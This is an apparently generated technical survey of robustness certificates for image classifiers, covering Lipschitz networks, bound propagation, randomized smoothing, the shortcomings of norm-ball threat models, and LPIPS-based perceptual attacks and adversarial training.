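# Robustness certificates beyond norm balls: perceptual, Wasserstein and generative-model perturbation sets

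## What a robustness certificate says and how one is computed

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. Researchers began to look for such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, yet a trained neural network puts them in a different class. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues described the effect independently in 2013 and 2014. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, recounts how researchers repeatedly proposed defences that worked against known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. A certificate rules out every attack within the set it covers, including those that nobody has invented yet.

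Most published certificates cover balls in an ℓp norm, which match human judgement of "the same image" poorly. Certificates for richer sets mostly adapt methods first developed for these balls, so the norm-ball case comes first.

### Terms, and an example with ten images

A classifier f takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a class. A neural network computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest.

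The perturbation set S(x), also called the threat model, contains the altered versions of x that an adversary may submit. An ℓp ball of radius ε around x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance. Papers often write radii in 255ths, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

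A certificate for x proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x). The certificate can be valid even when f(x) is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that has a counterexample in the perturbation set, so a certificate from a sound method is a guarantee. A method is complete if it certifies every input that has no counterexample. Complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

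Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten test images right. For six of those nine, nothing in S(x) changes the answer, so the true robust accuracy is 60%. An attacker searches the sets around all nine and finds counterexamples for two of the three vulnerable images, so accuracy under attack is 70%. A sound but incomplete method proves four of the six robust cases, which gives a certified accuracy of 40%. Outside toy examples, we know only the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, which bound the true robust accuracy from below and above.

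The gap between a network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack depends heavily on training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first, trained with certification in mind, had 79.21% accuracy on clean images, 68.39% under a standard suite of attacks, and 65.08% certified accuracy. The second, trained only on adversarial examples, had 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The paper puts its certified accuracy at roughly zero, although ten images are thin evidence for a percentage. The second network isn't necessarily fragile, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere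 up to 72%.

Certification methods fall into three families: Lipschitz networks, relaxation-based methods such as bound propagation, and randomized smoothing (*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, 2026).

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. The smallest L for which this holds is its Lipschitz constant.

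If a two-class network computes a single score f(x) whose sign gives the class, and f has Lipschitz constant at most K, then |f(x)|/K is a certified radius. The prediction cannot change at any smaller distance from x because the score cannot reach zero there. With more than two classes, one score can fall while another rises, so in the ℓ2 norm the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the score vector. The certified radius is then margin/(√2·L), where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores and L is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score vector.

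A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two ReLU units and one score:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score = h₁ − h₂

At x = (1, 0.5) the units give 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1. The first layer stretches ℓ2 distances by a factor of at most √2, the ReLU by at most 1, and the final subtraction by at most √2. Multiplying these gives K = 2, so the certified radius is 1/2. This radius is exact, because the shortest move that makes the score zero is lowering x₂ from 0.5 to 0, where the two units are equal.

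In ordinary deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far larger than the constant of the whole network. For example, a layer that doubles one coordinate and halves the other has constant 2, and so does its inverse. Applied in sequence, they leave the input unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1, but the product is 4. Over dozens of layers, this overestimate shrinks the certified radius almost to zero. The usual remedy is to build the network from layers for which the product is a tight bound, mainly layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains networks with one to two billion parameters by updating the weight matrices only along the manifold of orthogonal matrices, which keeps them orthogonal throughout training.

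A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is controlled. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

A Lipschitz certificate takes one forward pass to compute, less than any other family of certificates requires. However, the method restricts the architecture, because standard attention layers, the core of today's transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. The training loss must also encourage large margins, or the certified radii will be correct but too small to be useful.

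The argument requires only a distance on the inputs, which need not come from a norm, and a bound on how fast the scores can change with respect to that distance. Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for example, apply it to text, measuring distance by the number of edits. Certificates for perceptual and Wasserstein distances also rely on the freedom to choose the distance.

### Bound propagation

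Bound propagation encloses the whole input set in a simple shape and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer. If the final shape lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, so does every actual output.

The simplest shape is a box, and the method that uses it is called interval bound propagation. Let a box have centre c and half-width r in each coordinate. A linear layer Wx + b maps it into a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the new interval. The goal at the last layer is a lower bound on the true class's score minus each other class's score, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the method by that goal.

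In the tiny network above, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 0.5) lets each input change by up to 0.2. Each hidden unit adds or subtracts the two inputs, so its value can change by up to 0.4. The first unit therefore lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and the second between 0.1 and 0.9. The score is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which is positive, so the point is certified at this radius.

At a radius of 0.3, the first unit lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The second lies between −0.1 and 1.1 before the ReLU, and between 0 and 1.1 after it. The lower bound on the score is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the method certifies nothing, although the score never drops below 0.4 in this ball. The bound is loose because it pairs the lowest value of h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the highest value of h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.3, and no single input has both. At radius ε, the interval bound is 1 − 4ε and the true minimum is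 1 − 2ε, so the method stops certifying at a radius of 0.25 although the network is robust up to 0.5. The method is sound but incomplete, and the gap between its bound and the true minimum grows with depth.

There are two ways to tighten the bounds. The first is to improve the verifier, which can use linear bounds instead of plain intervals and, where these fail, split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This splitting is called branch and bound, and it makes the verifier complete if given enough time. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Melis and colleagues used, works this way. The second is to train the network so that bounds that are quick to compute are also tight. Surprisingly, training with the tighter linear bounds gives worse networks than training with crude intervals. Other researchers attribute this to the loss becoming discontinuous and harder to optimise. The strongest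 current methods combine the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. The combined loss is no longer a sound bound on the worst case, but the certificates remain sound because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

Certifiable networks are less accurate on clean images, especially at larger radii. At a radius of 8/255, the certifiable CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues classifies 53.69% of clean images correctly, compared with 73.55% for its adversarially trained teacher network.

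### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing puts no condition on the network. It replaces the base classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, whose answer at x is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

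R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal distribution has a share p of its mass. At p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so the radius is 2.33σ, or about 1.16 for σ = 0.5. If one also knows the probability q of the runner-up class, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large because q is at most 1 − p.

The reason is again a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier is. The class keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(p(x)) stays above zero, so the input must move at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)) before the class can lose it. The noise sets the Lipschitz constant, which the other approach has to build into the weights.

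Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network. In practice, one draws N noisy copies of the input, counts the votes and computes a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If the bound does not exceed 1/2, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, the certificate holds with confidence 1 − α, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if the classifier gives all N noisy copies the same label, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/N). With the common choice of N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99931 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 and the common settings, the cap is about 0.8. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that a standard smoothed classifier with this σ has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10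 of 35.30% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.

Adding more noise allows certification at larger radii but obscures the image. In the same experiments, σ = 1 gives 19.34% certified accuracy at radius 1, while accuracy at radius zero falls from 86.61% to 47.98%. The usual way to reduce this loss is now to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it, which makes it possible to use large pretrained classifiers. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image still took Sun and colleagues about 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

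### Sound for which set?

A certificate can be unsound because of an error in the proof or in the program that carries it out. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for Lipschitz networks and found exploitable flaws in an existing reference implementation. In one demonstration, the flawed certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a layer stretches its input, can also make a certificate unsound. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

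A certificate can also fall short because of the set it covers. A correct proof for an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 does not cover an image rotated by a few degrees if the rotation changes any pixel by more than 8/255. The set can also be too large and include inputs whose correct label is different, in which case a certificate guarantees that the model misclassifies some input. A better verifier fixes neither problem. Anyone can at least write down a norm ball and inspect it, but when a trained network defines the set, as with a learned perceptual distance or a generator, it takes experiments to check whether the stated set matches the intended one.

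A certificate requires computation, usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and leaves some gap between the stated perturbation set and the intended one. Richer sets are meant to close this gap, but they generally require more computation and reduce clean accuracy further.

### Where norm-ball certification stands

The following figures from 2025 and 2026 provide a scale for judging results on other perturbation sets. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) obtained the smoothing result in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by fine-tuning the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors.

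| Images and ball | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network, extra generated training images, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
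| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1.0 | Randomized smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |

Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has corners at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from its center, roughly twelve times the 36/255 in the third row, which partly explains why the third row looks so much better than the second.

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead, but the 64% rests on 100 test images, so sampling error alone is about nine points either way. Sun and colleagues report 48.0% at the same radius with a different smoothing method. The Lipschitz figure is lower, but its certificates have no failure probability. The hardest row for bound propagation is 8/255, where SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz architecture, reaches 40.39%. The best CIFAR-10 network keeps 74% accuracy under attack at this radius, but nobody has a certificate for it. It is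 not known how much of the difference is real robustness that verifiers cannot prove and how much would disappear under stronger attacks.

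## Why norm balls are both too small and too large

Ideally, a perturbation set would contain every altered image that people still put in the same class, and nothing else. Norm balls omit some changes that preserve an image's meaning and include others that alter it, often at the same radius.

### One digit, two changes

A 28×28 image shows a 1 as an upright white stroke (value 1) on black (value 0), 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, people still read a 1, but one column of 20 pixels goes from white to black and another from black to white. These 40 pixels each change by 1, so the ℓ2 distance between the two images is √40 ≈ 6.3.

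Suppose instead that we leave the stroke in place and add a white bar at its top, pointing left, 8 pixels long and 2 thick. The digit now looks like a 7. This changes 16 pixels, so the ℓ2 distance is √16 = 4.

Any ℓ2 ball around the 1 that contains the shifted 1 also contains the 7, and a ball of radius below 4 contains neither. The 7 is also closer than the shifted 1 in ℓ0 distance, which counts changed pixels. In the ℓ∞ norm, both images are at distance 1 from the original.

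Real digits with different labels can be close together in some norms. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. A 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in ℓ2, and a 3 and a 7 differed in 63 of their 784 pixels. The ℓ∞ norm looks better on this test, because both pairs are almost 1 apart, the largest possible distance. However, natural pairs are a weak test, since an adversary can build images that no dataset contains.

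### Harmless changes outside the ball

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, illustrate how norm balls can omit similar-looking images, using two CIFAR-10 photographs that Logan Engstrom and colleagues had slightly rotated and shifted. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck, although people see the same animals. The altered images lie at an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83 from the originals, out of a possible 55.43. Randomized smoothing with σ = 1 cannot certify a radius above about 3.8 even with 100,000 samples per image, so its certified regions are far too small to include these images.

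Training on norm balls does not close this gap. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that small rotations and translations still fool models hardened against ℓ∞ changes, and so do attacks bounded by a perceptual distance.

An attacker who works outside the ball can even obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with a method they call the Shadow Attack. It has no norm bound. It searches for a change that raises the classifier's loss while keeping three penalties low:

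- a penalty on shifts in the average of each colour channel
- a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels
- a penalty on changing red, green and blue by different amounts

The attack produces a smooth change in brightness that looks natural even when its norm is large. Against randomized smoothing, it optimizes the loss averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image. Once most noisy copies receive the same wrong label, smoothing certifies that label.

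The attack succeeded on every validation image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and a greyscale version succeeded on 98.5%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attack images and 0.47 for natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their images received larger radii on average, but on ImageNet they received smaller ones at the higher noise levels, with 0.38 for attack images and 0.61 for natural ones at σ = 0.5. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes, which may account for part of the difference. The attack also worked against bound propagation, which certified a wrong label on 33% of attack images and the correct label on 29% of natural images, averaged over eight large CIFAR-10 networks trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

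All of these certificates are true. The classifier labelled the original x correctly, so x must lie outside the certified ball around the received image x′, where every point gets the same wrong label. This argument works because norm balls are symmetric, meaning x′ lies in the ball around x exactly when x lies in the ball around x′. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that other perturbation sets lack this property. If an adversary may insert words into a text, for example, the defender has to consider deletions.

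Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest change of class but does not show whether the current class is right. In their extreme example, a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with a vote share of 0.75, is certified on every input but useless. They also warn that access to certificates helps attackers by showing them where not to search. The inability to show correctness matters mainly in deployment, where nobody knows the true label. Certified accuracy on a test set counts only correctly classified inputs, so for those inputs it rules out every successful attack inside the ball.

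Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but they expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other protections. They ask for research on this claim about user behavior.

### Label changes inside the ball

Suppose the perturbation set S(x) contains an image x′ whose true label differs from that of x. A certificate over S(x) proves that f(x′) = f(x), so any network f with this certificate must misclassify at least one of the two images.

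*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) calls such an x′ an invariance adversarial example, because a small change alters the true label but not the model's answer. It calls ordinary adversarial examples, where the answer changes but the true label does not, sensitivity-based. The paper defines ε*(x) as the distance from x to the nearest image with a different true label. If a correct answer at x is certified for a radius larger than ε*(x), the classifier provably mislabels that nearest image.

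This matters in practice if the radii in use exceed ε*(x). Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 online participants, who chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images from attacks designed to fool only a network, and a third saw images at a similar distance designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

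| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The problem is easy to miss because typical attacks at these distances leave the image readable (middle column), although the same balls also contain images that people misread. However, the CIFAR-10 radii are large. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might exclude every misleading image.

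Later evidence suggests that 8/255 is already too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the CIFAR-10 network that keeps 74% accuracy under attack at this radius. Three members of the team and OpenAI's model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid, either because no object was recognisable or because the image now showed a different class. That is about 7% of the whole test set, and without these images the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact share is uncertain because the raters were few and belonged to the research team. It could also be an undercount, because a single suite of attacks does not find every label change in a ball.

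Tramèr and colleagues ran the most direct test on a certified model. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at large radii. Their automated attack finds the closest match to a digit among training images of other classes, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moves the digit towards that match as far as the norm bound allows. One author also altered 50 random test digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the bound. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the automated attack changed the label for 37% of digits, and the manual edits changed it for 88%.

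At this radius, the certified network had a proven accuracy of 87% on the MNIST test set. On the automated examples, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. If the 50 digits are typical, at least three quarters of test digits have both a certificate and a label change inside the certified ball, because shares of 87% and 88% must overlap by at least 75%.

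A classifier can get such certificates because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Rounding each value to the nearer of 0 and 1 undoes almost any change of up to 0.4, so a network that learns to do something similar is barely affected by the change, while a person sees a dimmed digit with a new grey stroke. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to MNIST digits being so uniform that a network can reach high accuracy with features that people don't use. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained for large radii still agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

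### No radius fixes both errors

A ball with radius below ε*(x) omits harmless changes larger than its radius, and a ball with radius above ε*(x) contains label changes. A single radius could work only if every harmless change were smaller than every label change, which isn't true under simple distances. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison in the ℓ∞ norm. Noise, motion blur and a change of saturation, each of size 240/255, leave a rose hip recognisable, while another change of the same size turns the image into one of a different class.

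A distance without this defect would have to put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then store one labelled example of each class and classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Any distance defined before the task is solved is therefore a compromise.

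Sharif and colleagues tried SSIM, a hand-designed measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1. The rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original, while photographs of two different animals scored 0.89. Combining measures reduces only one kind of error at a time. A union of their perturbation sets still contains any label change that one of the sets contains, and an intersection still omits any harmless change that one of the sets omits.

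Muthukumar and colleagues instead use information about the task. For each input, they take the directions towards training images of other classes and measure how far a change moves along each one, relative to the distance at which the label would change. The largest value is the threat, so a strong blur can count as small and a slight move towards another class as large. The set of changes below a given threat is convex, so standard attacks work with it. The measure's accuracy depends on how well the training images represent the nearby classes.

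### The case for norm balls

A norm ball can be defined exactly without a trained model or any knowledge of the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes norms as imperfect models of perception that are useful because they give an explicit threat model. It is also simple to project a point back into the ball after an attack has moved it outside. Projection onto an ℓ∞ ball limits each pixel's change to at most ε, and projection onto an ℓ2 ball shrinks the whole change to length ε. Because everyone can use the same ball, results are comparable across papers, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences on this basis.

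Robustness on small norm balls is also necessary for robustness on richer sets. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ norm because digital sensors do not register changes below a certain size. Any set meant to contain all imperceptible changes must contain a ball of that size, so a classifier that fails on the ball also fails on the richer set.

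The argument applies only at radii where changes are imperceptible, and these radii vary. In human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people mostly missed small changes but often noticed those at 8/255. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), however, a panel of six election-security experts accepted ℓ∞ changes of 16/255 as imperceptible on physical examples.

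A certificate in one norm also carries over poorly to another. Cullen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 ball of radius r in d dimensions contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a problem with training for small radii. MNIST networks trained for ℓ∞ radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the label-changing digits, which lie at distances of 0.3 and 0.4. The training had therefore made the networks insensitive to much larger changes than it was meant to cover. This evidence comes from one simple dataset. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a model's label the same, treats the effect of small-radius robustness on such changes as an open question.

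## Balls in a perceptual distance: definition, attacks and training

A norm compares two images pixel by pixel, so a slight shift of the picture can count as a larger change than a new stroke on a digit. Learned perceptual distances instead compare a neural network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, on the two images. A popular one is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They collected a large set of human judgements of image similarity and found that distances between activations matched them much better than older measures such as SSIM did. This held across architectures, and even for networks trained without labels.

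Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into a perturbation set and developed attacks and a training method for it.

### LPIPS step by step

LPIPS needs a fixed convolutional network. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with one value per channel at each position. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance as follows:

1. Pass each image through the network and keep the activations of chosen layers. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, these are the outputs of the first five ReLU steps.
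2. At each position, divide the vector of channel values by its ℓ2 length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. Divide all values in a layer of width w and height h by √(w·h), so that layers with many positions do not outweigh layers with few.
4. Join all the values into one long vector φ(x).
5. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two vectors, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, and the values at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The normalised vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart, and dividing by √4 for the four positions gives a distance of 0.14. If the values change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) instead, the normalised vectors are identical and the distance is zero. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative sizes of the channel values at each position, not on their overall magnitude.

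AlexNet's ReLU activations are never negative, so two normalised vectors at the same position are at most √2 apart. Over five layers, the distance therefore cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. The usual radii of 0.5 and 1 are about 16% and 32% of this bound.

LPIPS radii from different papers may not be comparable. The original formula, which *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) reproduces, scales each channel by a weight learned from human judgements and adds up squared differences. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) therefore treats the standard LPIPS value as a squared distance between feature vectors. Laidlaw and colleagues do not square the distance, and they leave out the weights because Zhang and colleagues had found that LPIPS works well without them. Even if the weights are ignored, their radius of 0.5 would be 0.25 in the squared form.

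### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal distance d\*, which would measure how different two images look to people. Below some threshold, which may depend on the image, people cannot tell the two apart. The perceptual threat model contains every change below that threshold. Nobody can compute d\*, so they substitute LPIPS and obtain the neural perceptual threat model:

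S(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}.

Even the ideal perceptual set is narrower than the set of all altered images that people would still put in the same class. In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues studied the broader idea of "unrestricted adversarial examples", meaning any image that a classifier and people label differently. A photograph with a sticker added can be an unrestricted adversarial example, because people still put it in the same class, but it lies outside the perceptual set because the sticker is plainly visible.

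An advantage of leaving out visible changes is that the ideal set contains no label changes, because an image that looks identical to the original has the same label. An LPIPS ball has this property only to the extent that LPIPS matches human perception at the chosen radius.

### Why projection is hard, and two attacks

The attacker looks for an image x′ in the ball that maximises a loss L, defined as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The classifier misclassifies x′ when L is positive.

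The standard attack on norm balls, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes the step that raises the loss fastest for a given distance and projects the result back into the ball if necessary. Both operations have simple formulas for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but projection onto an LPIPS ball does not, because the ball's boundary depends on a nonlinear network. The ball also need not be convex, so a straight line between two allowed images can leave it.

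Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate projections. The first searches the line between the attacked image and the original, halving the interval ten times to find a point at distance ε. The second uses Newton's method to move the image against the gradient of the distance, estimating the step size from the slope, and usually gets inside the ball in two or three steps. Neither is guaranteed to find the closest allowed image.

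**Perceptual PGD (PPGD)** also has to approximate the step that raises the loss. Near the current image, φ(x + δ) is roughly φ(x) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels. Under this approximation, the best step of LPIPS length η is

δ = η·(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ∇L‖₂,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ favours changes that LPIPS barely registers.

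In a two-pixel example, changing the second pixel adds four times as much LPIPS distance as changing the first by the same amount, and the gradient of the loss is (1, 2). A step of LPIPS length 1 along the gradient is (0.12, 0.25), which raises the loss by 0.62. The formula gives the step (0.89, 0.11), which raises it by 1.12. The better step mostly changes the first pixel, although the loss is more sensitive to the second.

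For a 224×224 colour image, JᵀJ is about 150,000 × 150,000, too large to invert directly. PPGD instead solves JᵀJδ = ∇L approximately with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of JᵀJ with a vector. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

**The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA)** replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

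L(f(x′), y) − λ·max(0, d(x′, x) − ε),

where y is the correct label. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the excess distance outside it. If λ is too small, the attack ends outside the ball, and if it is too large, the attack gives up too much loss to stay inside. LPA therefore starts at λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds, multiplying λ by ten after any round that ends outside. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back. With 40 steps per round, the attack needs about 600 forward and 400 backward passes per image.

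Either attack can measure distance with a separate network or with the classifier under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for their main evaluations, because measuring distance with the classifier itself would give each classifier a different ball.

The choice of projection strongly affects the measured accuracy. On one perceptually trained network and one AlexNet ball of radius 0.5, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with the line search and 28.7% with Newton's method, while LPA left 4.2% and 2.4% respectively. Using only PPGD with the line search would have overestimated robustness by more than 40 percentage points.

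### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) applies adversarial training to the LPIPS ball. At each step, it looks for the allowed image with the highest loss and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. Running the full LPA each time would be too slow, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, which skips the final projection and runs a single round in which λ rises from 1 to 10.

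Without the projection, some training images fall outside the ball, so Fast-LPA can't be used for evaluation, but skipping the projection helps training. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues measured union accuracy, the share of test images on which a classifier withstands all of several attacks. It was 21.9% when they trained without the projection and 5.8% with it. Union accuracy also depended sharply on the radius, since training without the projection at a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gave only 4.9%. They conclude that skipping the projection works like using a larger radius.

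One variant of PAT computes the distance with a separate, pretrained AlexNet. The other uses the network being trained, so the ball changes as the weights change. This network starts with random weights, but LPIPS distances from an untrained network still agreed with human judgements better than ℓ2 distances did.

The two variants measure distance with different networks, so their radii are on different scales. On CIFAR-10, the same kinds of attack had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13 under AlexNet and 0.88 under a perceptually trained ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained with a radius of 1 for AlexNet and 0.5 for the self-measured distance. The AlexNet variant reached a higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at a radius of 0.7 this fell to 16.7%, below the self-measured variant. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the larger radius rather than a better distance measure.

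PAT attacks only the training images that the network already classifies correctly, in order to protect clean accuracy. In the self-measured variant on CIFAR-10, this restriction raised clean accuracy from 74.5% to 82.4% and lowered union accuracy from 26.8% to 21.9%.

### How well LPIPS matches human judgement

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on paid Amazon Mechanical Turk participants. Participants saw a photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. They said whether the images were the same or different. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

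Besides PPGD and LPA, the study covered five attacks that do not use LPIPS: the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The JPEG attack changes the frequency components that JPEG compression stores, StAdv moves pixels by small distances, and ReColorAdv shifts colours. The table shows each attack at the middle of three sizes. Each success rate is for a network trained against the same attack.

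| Attack and size | Called "different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| ℓ2, 1200/255 (about 4.7) | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG, 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv, 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
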